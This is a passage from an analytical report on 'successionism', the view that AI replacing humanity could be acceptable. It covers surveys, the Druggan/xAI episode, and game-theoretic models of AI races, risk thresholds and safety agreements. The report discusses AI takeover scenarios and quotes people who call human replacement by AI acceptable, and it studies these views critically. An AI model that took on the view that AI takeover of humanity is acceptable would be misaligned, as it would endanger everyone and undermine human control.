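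Critch's estimates are still some evidence, because he has worked among AI researchers for years and probably would not have arrived at 10% if he had never met anyone who thought this way. Both estimates cover only people who accept extinction and leave out those who would hand control to AI but keep humans alive, so the share who accept some kind of succession could be higher than his figures. If he has met an unusual sample, his figures could also be much too high for the share who accept extinction.

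### What the surveys measured instead

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AI researchers or the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Existing surveys are mostly about how likely a catastrophe is or how worried people are about it.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. On one question, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This figure doesn't measure how many would object to that outcome. Another question asked respondents to divide their probabilities between outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", but it gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a successionist had no obvious way to record the view that extinction might turn out well.

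Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a large British project that asked researchers about their concerns more openly. The team analysed answers from nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with apocalyptic ones. This doesn't show that they would accept replacement. A researcher may leave extinction off her list of concerns because she thinks it impossible or too remote to worry about, or because she wouldn't mind it, though this last group could be tiny.

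The evidence about the general public is slightly better. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that more than three-quarters of an American sample thought people should prevent human extinction, but their question did not mention a successor. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, found that nearly two-thirds of American adults wanted superhuman AI to be built either never or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Most of these people would presumably reject succession. Some might answer differently if asked about a gentle decline in births followed by happy machines, which is not what most people imagine when they hear "extinction".

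A useful survey would have to ask about several cases separately. Researchers could ask whether respondents would accept a comfortable life under AI control, and whether they would accept a peaceful end to humanity that left only machines. They would also need to vary whether the machines are described as conscious, because a single question would not separate conditional successionists from unconditional ones.

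Small percentages in a survey would be hard to interpret. In 2013 the American firm Public Policy Polling asked voters whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and 4% said yes. Some were probably joking or had chosen the wrong answer by mistake. If 5% of AI researchers said they were happy for machines to replace humanity, it would be sensible to ask follow-up questions before drawing conclusions. To answer honestly, the researchers would also need to trust that their employers would never see their answers.

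### The engineer who left xAI

Michael Druggan worked at xAI, Musk's AI company, until 2025. In posts on X, he argued that a future AI might have "10^100 times the moral significance of a human", and that it would then be extremely selfish of him to try to prevent it from existing. TechIssuesToday reports that he said this would be true even if the AI threatened him or the people he cared about most, and that xAI fired him over his posts.

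Druggan's own account supports this. AI Frontiers quotes his announcement that he no longer worked at the company because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". He doesn't say in that sentence whether the company dismissed him or pressed him to resign, but he had no obvious motive to invent the reason he gives.

He later insisted that he was not "anti-human" and did not want extinction, and described his position as a "worthy successor" philosophy. This is compatible with what he had posted, since a person can be willing to die for something he considers more important without wanting to die. But he had also said he would accept the same danger to his family, who may not have agreed.

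Druggan's departure suggests that some successionists have a good reason to keep quiet. If an engineer can lose his job over a philosophical post, his colleagues will hesitate to write one, and public statements will understate how many people agree. But one case can't show how many people are keeping quiet, or whether any are. xAI is also an unusual company, because its founder, Elon Musk, had been telling the story of his quarrel with Page for years. An employer with no such history might have ignored the posts. When Druggan left, several commentators pointed out that Musk had promised in August 2023 to pay the legal bills of anyone whose employer treated them unfairly for posting on X.

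Some people may also sound more successionist than they are because they want to look bold, or at least not timid. Qureshi summarises a 2026 interview in which the journalist Jasmine Sun described "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Sun said that the way to gain status there was to build something disruptive and advertise it with a slogan about replacing all human labour. Replacing labour is not the same as replacing people, but a slogan is usually too short to make the difference clear.

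Public statements could undercount or overcount successionists. Employees of large companies probably have more reason to hide such views for fear of losing their jobs, while founders looking for attention have more to gain from being outrageous.

### Who could act on it

Nobody in the table runs a leading AI laboratory. Sutton worked for Google DeepMind until 2023, but he is a professor in Alberta and his influence comes mainly from his ideas. Schmidhuber is also an academic. Verdon runs a company that designs computer chips, Faggella runs a market-research firm, and Shiller and Adelstein write philosophy. Barnett's company, Mechanize, is more directly involved in building AI. It makes training environments that AI developers can use to teach their models office work, but it does not decide whether they release those models.

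None of the people who run the leading laboratories seems to have publicly endorsed succession. Sam Altman came fairly close to the subject in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", where he guessed that humans would either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He hoped for the merge, which makes him a transhumanist on this point, though it is unclear whether ordinary humans would have much of a place in the result.

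AI Frontiers argues that the more serious danger comes from utilitarians inside the companies, above all at Anthropic. Much of its evidence concerns personal ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central organisations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, used to be married to William MacAskill, another founder of the movement.

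These connections show that effective altruists have had influence at Anthropic, but they are poor evidence of what anyone there thinks about succession. Housemates often have different moral views, and many effective altruists went into AI to prevent human extinction. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Its remaining argument is that a utilitarian might one day accept some risk to humanity for the sake of enormous numbers of happy AIs. That may be true of some utilitarians, but showing that it is true of a particular executive would require asking that executive.

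Employees who are not on the board can also matter. Sun argues that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may affect decisions for a whole civilisation. An engineer who chooses which behaviours to reward in a model, or whether to report a worrying test result, has influence that most voters lack. But engineers work in teams and others check their work, so a lone successionist could not easily hand the future to AI. A hundred who agreed with one another might be able to do more, but nobody knows whether any laboratory has that many.

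Larry Page is the most important uncertain case. He is the only person with a strong reputation as a successionist who also has formal power over a leading laboratory, but his opinions are known only from other people's recollections. He stepped down in 2019 as chief executive of Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, but he still sits on its board. He and his Google co-founder Sergey Brin hold just over half of the shareholder votes, so together they could replace Alphabet's directors. There is no public sign that Page has used his power to bring about succession. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, with Page in charge, it reportedly agreed to a request from DeepMind's founders for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology.

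## How accepting replacement changes the decision to build

Two AI developers can agree on the chance that their next system will take over and still make opposite decisions about building it, because one minds a takeover much less than the other. By a rough calculation, this difference in attitude can have an enormous effect on the decision when a developer decides alone, but it may have none when a rival is going to build anyway.

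### One developer and no rivals

Suppose the director of a company must decide whether to build a superintelligence, and nobody else is able to. She judges every outcome on a single scale. W is the value of success, meaning that the system works and humans stay in control. H is the value of not building. C is the takeover value, meaning how good or bad she thinks a takeover would be. If the probability of a takeover is *p*, the expected value of building is:

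(1 − p)W + pC

Building is worthwhile if this is greater than H. Rearranging gives the risk threshold, the highest probability of takeover at which she would still build:

p* = (W − H) / (W − C)

The numerator is what she gains if all goes well, and the denominator is how much more she values the best outcome than a takeover. The less she minds a takeover, the smaller the denominator and the higher her threshold.

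Suppose three directors all set W at 100 and H at 0. Ann, a humanist, thinks a takeover would be ten times as bad as success would be good. Ben thinks it would be as bad as success would be good. Cora thinks it would be no worse than never building the system. These values are illustrative, as are the values and probabilities in later examples about these directors. Only the proportions between the values matter.

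| Director | Takeover value (C) | Risk threshold (p*) | Expected value of building at 20% risk | At 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1000 | 9% | −120 | −450 |
| Ben | −100 | 50% | +60 | 0 |
| Cora | 0 | 100% | +80 | +50 |

Ann and Ben agree that the risk of takeover is 20%. For Ann, the chance of success adds 80 to the expected value of building and the chance of takeover subtracts 200, which leaves −120, so she stops. For Ben, the chance of success also adds 80 but the chance of takeover subtracts only 20, which leaves 60, so he builds. They decide differently because Ann considers takeover ten times as bad as Ben does, not because either is mistaken about the technology.

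Ben thinks a takeover would be a disaster, so he is not a successionist. A developer can accept much more risk than Ann would without welcoming replacement, just by finding it less dreadful than she does. Only Cora finds a takeover acceptable, and she will build unless a takeover is certain. If she came to think a takeover was better than not building, she would build even if it were certain. If she valued a takeover above success, W − C would be negative and the formula would no longer apply. She would then prefer the more dangerous of two designs.

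A conditional successionist has to calculate C as an average, weighted by how likely each kind of takeover is. Suppose Dan values a takeover by conscious, flourishing machines at 100, and one by machines that feel nothing at −1000. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the machines would be conscious and flourishing, his C is −890 and his threshold is 10%, hardly different from Ann's. His threshold rises to 18% if he puts that chance at 50%, and to 91% if he puts it at 90%. So accepting replacement in principle may barely affect what someone does, unless he is also fairly sure that the machines that would take over meet his conditions.

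The formula also assumes that people will trade any outcome against any other if the odds are good enough. Someone who objects to succession because nobody has consented to it may refuse that trade even if the risk is only 1%.

### What shared evidence can change

If good evidence from new experiments persuaded all three directors that the risk is 50%, not 20%, it might stop only Ben. Ann had already stopped. Ben would now expect neither a net gain nor a net loss from building, so he could decide either way. Cora would expect a smaller gain than before but would still build.

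Evidence about the risk changes what someone does only if it moves their estimate across their threshold. Below 9%, all three would build. Between 9% and 50%, Ann and Ben would disagree about whether to build, however carefully they measured the risk. Even a safety finding that raised their estimate from 15% to 45% would change neither decision, because Ann would already have stopped at 15% and Ben would still build at 45%.

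Safety research can raise the chance of an AI takeover by making someone willing to build. Suppose the risk is 60%, so neither Ann nor Ben builds, and Cora doesn't have a company. A safety researcher then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 40%. Ann still refuses, but Ben now builds, and the chance of a takeover rises from zero to 40%. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) calls a similar problem a "risk compensation effect", though in that version the people who go ahead care more about their own survival than about humanity's. The technique may still be worth publishing, because it also lowers the risk from anyone who would have built at 60%.

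Disputes about AI risk seem to be more often about causes and forecasts than about values, such as whether an AI takeover would be good. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. On average, 40.1% of these were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and 25.7% were about forecasts. Only 11.1% were about values, although values made up 16.6% of the premises in the arguments.

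The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy hold nearly opposite views of the danger, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about *p*, so evidence could in principle lead them to agree. Koçak and colleagues tried to recover values that speakers had left unstated, so their result doesn't just reflect people taking their values for granted. They could still have missed a guest who privately welcomed replacement but chose not to say so to a large audience. Their findings suggest that the disagreement between Ann and Cora is unusual, but it would also be unusually hard to settle with more research.

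### When a rival will build anyway

Few developers think they are deciding alone. Suppose a rival is certain to build whatever the director does. If she stays out, the probability of a takeover is *q*, and if the rival succeeds in keeping the system under control, that outcome is worth R to her. If she joins, the probability of a takeover is *p*, and success is worth W as before. She should now join if:

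(1 − p)W + pC > (1 − q)R + qC

C appears on both sides, because the rival's system could take over too. If joining makes no difference to the risk, *p* equals *q*, and the two terms cancel. What remains is:

W > R

Takeover value no longer affects the comparison. At a risk of 20%, with R at 40, joining is better than staying out by 48 points for each of Ann, Ben and Cora. Ann expects −120 if she joins and −168 if she doesn't. Both prospects horrify her, but her horror gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Accepting replacement therefore doesn't change the decision for someone who thinks the race will be equally dangerous with or without her.

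Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the same result in a model of two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The country that deploys first pays a cost, I, and wins a prize, V. If the system turns out to be misaligned, both countries suffer a loss, D. In the simplest case, where the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

First to deploy: (1 − p)V − pD − I

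Second: −pD

Subtracting one payoff from the other removes D, the loss from a disaster. Being first is therefore better whenever the prize, V, is greater than I / (1 − p), where I is the cost and p is the risk of disaster. If I is 10 and p is 20%, any prize above 12.5 is enough, whether D is a hundred or a trillion.

But deploying first can be a terrible bet even when it is better than coming second. With the same cost and risk, a country with no rival would want a prize of at least 37.5 before risking a loss of 100, and at least 262.5 before risking a loss of 1,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for prizes below that minimum that would still lead a country with a rival to deploy, even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region gets wider as the disaster gets worse. It doesn't exist for someone like Cora, who counts a takeover as no loss. She would deploy at the same moment as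 everyone else but would not think of it as a tragedy.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, as long as its enemy also holds back. The harm from a nuclear war therefore counts only against striking, and the worse the war would be, the stronger the reason not to start it. In the AI race, the model assumes that the other side will deploy anyway, so waiting protects nobody.

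The model gives both countries the same D, and Tan leaves the case where they differ, which matters most for successionism, to later research. But D still cancels in that case, because each country compares only its own two payoffs. If Ann led one country and Cora the other, each would subtract her own D from itself and get zero, and both would race because winning is better than losing.

### When joining changes the risk

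The cancellation requires *p* to equal *q* exactly, which is a strong assumption. A new competitor may frighten the others into cutting their safety tests short, or may hire engineers who would otherwise have worked on something harmless. It could also bring better safety methods that everyone copies.

Suppose the risk of a takeover is 10% if the director stays out and 20% if she joins, with R still at 40. Staying out is then worth 36 + 0.1C and joining is worth 80 + 0.2C, where C is the value of a takeover. Ann expects −64 from staying out and −120 from joining, so she abstains. Ben expects 26 from staying out and 60 from joining, so he joins. Any director who values a takeover below −440 should stay out.

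These figures assume that Ben is certain to beat the rival if he joins. If joining gave him only an even chance, a safe outcome would be worth 70 to him on average, halfway between W and R. He would still join, because joining would be worth 36 to him and staying out 26, but the advantage of joining would be much smaller.

A more general way to put it is to ask how much *extra* risk a director would accept in order to join. The answer has nearly the same form as the original threshold:

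p − q < (1 − q)(W − R) / (W − C)

If the risk starts at 10%, Ann would tolerate about 5 more percentage points, Ben 27 and Cora 54. The rival gives Ann a reason to take part, but she will do so only if she adds very little risk.

The effect reverses if joining makes the race safer. Suppose the risk is 20% if the director stays out and 10% if she joins, perhaps because she has better methods and her success would keep a careless rival from deploying. The table gives the expected value of joining minus that of staying out, with W at 100 and R at 40 throughout.

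| Director | Joining leaves the risk at 20% | Joining raises it from 10% to 20% | Joining lowers it from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (C = −1000) | +48 | −56 | +158 |
| Ben (C = −100) | +48 | +34 | +68 |
| Cora (C = 0) | +48 | +44 | +58 |

In the last column, the humanist has by far the strongest reason to race. Tan calls this additional incentive the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the chance that one's own system is safe and the chance that the rival's is. The more someone dreads a catastrophe, the more she will give up to stop a careless rival from causing it, so a humanist who believes she is the careful one can race harder than a successionist who fears catastrophe less. If both companies believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong, and both will hurry.

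Fear of the rival can also make a humanist join the race. Ann sets R at 40 because she thinks the rival's success would be a decent result. If she thought it would bring a cruel dictatorship and set R below about −22, she would join even though joining doubled the risk of takeover. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had joined because its director feared a rival's success or because she found replacement by machines acceptable.

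So accepting replacement most affects the decision of a developer who knows it could make the race more dangerous. Whether developers are in that position depends partly on how others respond. For example, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can limit their shared risk by pausing, and find that a high enough risk rules out all-out racing.

### High thresholds without a successor

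Any of the three values in the threshold formula can produce a high threshold. Someone may accept great danger because they think success would be extremely good or the present is very bad, without wanting machines to replace humanity.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes. If superintelligence could cure ageing, even a very dangerous attempt to build it might give the average person more years of life than no attempt.

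His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they get about 1,400, because that is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Building then increases life expectancy as long as the risk, *x*, satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

With W at 1,400, H at 40 and C at 0, the formula for p* gives a limit of about 97%. But a C of 0 here means no more years of life for anyone, whereas Cora's zero means that a takeover would be no worse than not building. On Cora's scale, where not building is 0 and success is 100, universal death is about −3. The loss looks small because most people would lose only a few decades, compared with the 1,400 years they might gain.

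The acceptable risk depends on how many years success would add and how many a person has left. If success added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would be 33%. Someone with just ten years left could accept 67% for the same gain. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ in this way, and says that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

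The simplest model implies that a person who expects to live 40 more years would accept a 90% chance of dying today in exchange for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, because the average is 140 years. Most healthy adults would refuse. Bostrom accounts for this in a later model, where each additional year is worth a little less than the one before, and it makes him more cautious. He also considers delays that allow time for safety work, which are often better than launching at once.

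More troublingly, an average can hide who is harmed. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simplest model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill nine people in ten, provided that the survivors lived for 1,400 years, though hardly anyone would compare such a launch to surgery. His more complicated models give extra weight to people who are badly off, but this mostly favours launching sooner, and it doesn't give anyone a right to refuse.

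The model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. It leaves aside future generations and digital minds that might matter morally, so his result does not depend on AI having a good life after we are gone. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view. The paper does not recommend any particular policy. Its critics doubt that readers will remember these qualifications. Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worried that AI will kill him before he is 65, reads the paper in *Full Speed Ahead* as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

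Economists have found that the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how much people value getting richer. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones compares the growth that AI might bring with the chance that it kills everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the gains could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. The acceptable risk is far lower if the benefits of wealth tail off faster. In one standard version of his model, doubling your income gives you half of all the wellbeing that more money could add, so even enormous growth justifies little risk.

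The prospect of longer life weakens that caution, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, Jones says that if AI could halve the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to 25% or more.

At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner deciding on everyone's behalf would accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. On Ann's scale, that corresponds to a takeover value of about −36,000. The 0.28% and 97% figures both come from models that treat extinction as a loss, yet the gap between them is far wider than the gap between Ann and Ben.

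Other dangers can also raise the threshold, by lowering H. Binder points out that a government threatened by nuclear war may accept more risk from AI than would be best for humanity. If Ann feared such a war and lowered H from 0 to −50, her threshold would rise from 9% to 14%, even though she still thought a takeover would be just as bad.

A developer's willingness to take a large risk is therefore poor evidence that he is a successionist. What would change his mind is better evidence. If ordinary medicine could give everyone another 700 years, the limit on acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 50%, and Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait. Someone who wanted machines to inherit the universe would not have that reason to wait. He might be more willing to build the AI if he learnt that it would have a rich and happy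 existence after killing everyone, whereas this would make no difference to the patient in Bostrom's analogy.

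## What successionists do to a race and to agreements

Ann, Ben and Cora each treated their rival's behaviour as fixed. In a real race, developers respond to one another, so a single successionist can change how careful the others are and how many companies take part.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which taking precautions slows a team down. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

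A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They start with a race in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But each of the *n* teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and would now win with a riskier system. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

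s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With illustrative values of 0.8 for μ and 0.5 for *e*, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. The risk rises to 47% with three teams and 68% with five.

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the same two-team race, the average risk is 64% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up. The average risk is 49% if both teams know both capabilities. The race is always safest in this model when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, but that would be hard to arrange among companies that publish their test results. Armstrong and colleagues think enmity is easier to reduce, for instance by merging teams or agreeing on common aims.

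### A team that would accept the disaster

If the disaster is an AI takeover, a successionist would rate it at some value *d* rather than 0. Armstrong and colleagues never vary this value, so the extension that follows is this report's own.

An extra unit of safety is now worth only 1 − d to the winner. If *d* is 0.9, safety is worth a tenth as much to her as to a team that rates a takeover at 0. The advantage of winning is still *se*, because an equally careful rival would run the same risk of takeover. If every team has the same *d*, they settle on:

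s = μ(1 − d) / (en)

So valuing a takeover at 0.9 has the same effect as multiplying enmity by ten. But enmity would probably fall, because someone content with any successor may not care much which company builds it, or who controls the AI if humans keep control. Lower enmity gives her less reason to hurry. The table shows how much this matters for two teams, with μ at 0.8.

| Both teams are | Value of takeover (d) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Risk of takeover |
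|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanists | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Successionists who badly want to win | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Successionists who care much less who wins | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Successionists who hardly care who wins | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0% |

The successionists in the last row are safer than the humanists. They don't mind losing the race, so they have no reason to skip precautions, and they still slightly prefer success to a takeover. If they thought a takeover was exactly as good as success, they would have no reason to take precautions.

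The result therefore depends on the ratio e / (1 − d). For the directors in the earlier examples it equals (W − R) / (W − C), which is about 0.05 for Ann, 0.3 for Ben and 0.6 for Cora. A philosopher who takes the point of view of the universe might have very little enmity. The head of a company, though, has a fortune and a reputation at stake, and accepting replacement by machines does not make those less attractive. Enmity therefore seems likely to fall less among the people who run AI companies than among successionists in general.

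### One successionist among humanists

A race in which only one team is successionist works differently. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader's safety will equal its lead divided by *e*, so if *e* is 0.5, its safety will be 0.8. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

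The risk here depends on the follower's values rather than the leader's. If the follower is a successionist with *d* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.5, it will take almost any risk to win, and the leader can stay ahead only by reducing its own safety to 0.4. That raises the risk of takeover from 20% to 60%, even though the leader is a humanist. The risk rises no further because even a follower that takes no precautions could not overtake a leader with a safety of 0.4.

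If the successionist is ahead of the humanist, the risk stays at 20%. The leader still prefers success to a takeover, so it takes as much care as it can without losing. This result depends heavily on the assumption that safety's only drawback is lost speed. In practice, safety tests also take money and engineers' time, which a successionist leader would have less reason to spend. Leaders are also rarely sure how far ahead they are, so they have to decide how much risk to accept for a better chance of winning.

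A humanist follower can also make the race more dangerous. She may fear that a successionist would use even a perfectly obedient AI to hand the world to machines. If she thinks that would be as bad as losing control of the AI, her enmity is 1, and the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4, as it would if the follower were a successionist.

### OpenAI as a reaction to Page

Musk says that a fear like this led him to found a competitor. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the court in April 2026, as Roytburg reports. He had put at least $38 million into the laboratory. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. Evidence submitted before the trial indicated that he and Sam Altman agreed that year to build AI more responsibly than the companies controlled by Page,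 Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk also recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google. In testimony quoted by Dawn, he said that Page never spoke to him again after that.

Musk gave another reason besides Page's opinions. He told jurors he did not want companies like Google to be the only ones controlling the future of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. That would be a reason to compete with Google even if a humanist ran it. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that lawyers disputed how important safety was to him. Musk also argued that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money on it, but later acknowledged that his own company xAI is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

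The testimony is decent evidence that Page's attitude was one of Musk's motives for helping to start OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would not exist otherwise. It hardly matters here whether Page really was a successionist, because Musk only had to believe he was. OpenAI, which was meant to be a careful alternative, went on to release ChatGPT, and Musk founded xAI to compete with it five years after leaving its board.

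Tan cites xAI as an example of the saviour premium at work. In the earlier example, with a cost of 10 and a 20% risk, a country would race for any prize above 12.5. If its leader believes that the rival's system has a 30% risk, and that a disaster would cost her country 100, the premium is 10 and the smallest prize worth racing for becomes:

(10 − 100 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0

She would deploy first for no prize, while a leader who counted a takeover as no loss would still want a prize of 12.5. A careless successionist can therefore speed up a race mainly by frightening others into racing.

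### Does more danger slow a race down?

In Tan's model, making the disaster worse never leads anyone to wait. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment. A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

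The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters would strike if the firms kept racing:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with the safety threshold will not both stay there.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back is.

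With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years, those hazards mean about a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. These numbers only illustrate the model and are not estimates of where real companies would stop.

The two models differ because Tan assumes that a rival will deploy regardless of what one does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can slow down or speed up at any time, so one firm's restraint can encourage the other's. Tan mentions a third model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which restraint can last if players agree on it before the race begins and would lose more from misalignment than they would gain by going first.

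The loss also differs between the models. In Tan's, it is a fixed amount for each country, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. Wanting to stay in business is enough to make these firms hold back, though Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

A successionist owner might not want even that very much. Suppose both owners think a flourishing successor would make up for nine-tenths of what they would lose. They should act as if the hazard were a tenth as large, as a rough extension of the model. Two ordinary firms facing a hazard of 1.2 would not race regardless, but these two would treat it as 0.12 and race.

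If only one owner is a successionist, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that both firms have the same interests. But Fudenberg and Koh argue partly that a firm can safely pause because its rival also wants to avoid disaster, and a humanist could not count on that with a successionist rival. If Tan's assumptions are right, the developers would have raced anyway, so a successionist makes little difference. A successionist does much more harm when the other developers could have restrained one another.

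### It takes only one

A takeover needs only one builder. Suppose 20 organisations are each able to build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 5% chance of having a leader who would go ahead when everyone else refused. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The 5% is only an example, and Critch's similar figure was not about the heads of laboratories. With four capable organisations instead of 20, the chance of at least one successionist leader would be 19%. The chance would also be lower if leaders tended to think alike, because successionists would more often appear together. If all 20 leaders always agreed, it would be 5%.

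Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same formula for a different problem. They imagine people who all want what is best for everyone but sometimes misjudge what that is. If each can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. In 1859, for example, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported some European rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done but had not. He expected little harm, but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

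The danger that somebody goes ahead with a harmful project grows quickly with the number of people who could. Suppose the project's harm is about the same size as the typical error people make in judging its value. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project good, and with four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, treat being the only one in favour as a sign that they are probably wrong, and demand a larger expected benefit before acting. These will do little to stop Cora. If 19 other directors refuse to build, she learns nothing new about AI, because she already knows that they dislike takeovers more than she does. She has made no mistake that better evidence could correct, and she might not regret the result.

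A conditional successionist could still make the kind of mistake that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Imagined as an example, ten laboratories would each build a successor only if it were conscious, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is conscious. There is then a 65% chance that at least one makes the mistake. That laboratory would have good reason to regret it, so conditional successionists have some reason to follow the advice to distrust a lone optimistic judgement.

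Another remedy is for people with different values to agree to obey a majority vote, even if they still think the majority is wrong. But this only helps if the successionist agrees to be bound by the vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider five nations able to alter the climate, one of which wants a vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it may be fair to exclude that nation from the vote, though this would not stop it from acting.

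The same arithmetic applies to blocking a treaty. If a treaty takes effect only when all 20 organisations have signed, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 64% chance that it never takes effect. A treaty would be safer if it began with whoever is willing and gave its members a way to restrain everyone else.

### What would keep an agreement together

Agreements to slow down usually begin with an appeal to shared danger, which can work well on a humanist. The table uses the earlier values, with success worth 100, no AI worth 0, a rival's success worth 40, and a 20% risk of takeover no matter who builds the AI.

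| Director | Gain from building if the rival builds anyway | Gain from building if the rival has agreed not to | Penalty needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (C = −1000) | +48 | −120 | None |
| Ben (C = −100) | +48 | +60 | More than 60 |
| Cora (C = 0) | +48 | +80 | More than 80 |

Ann races only because her rival does, so she wants to stop once she trusts the rival to stop. Ben and Cora have more to gain from breaking an agreement than from joining a race, because nobody else would be competing for the prize while the agreement held. Warning Cora about the danger again will not help, since she already accepts that the risk is 20%.

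Even an accident might not change a successionist's mind. Tan argues that a "warning shot", a disaster that humanity survives, would not slow a race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It might even speed the race up, if people who trusted only themselves became more afraid of what their rivals would do. The threat of a renewed race is also a weak punishment for a successionist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other to an agreement by threatening to race forever if either breaks it, but the threat works because both would lose from such a race.

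A penalty can work on someone who isn't afraid of a takeover. If *k* is the chance that a developer who breaks the agreement is caught and made to pay, the penalty has to satisfy:

penalty > [(1 − p)W + pC − H] / k

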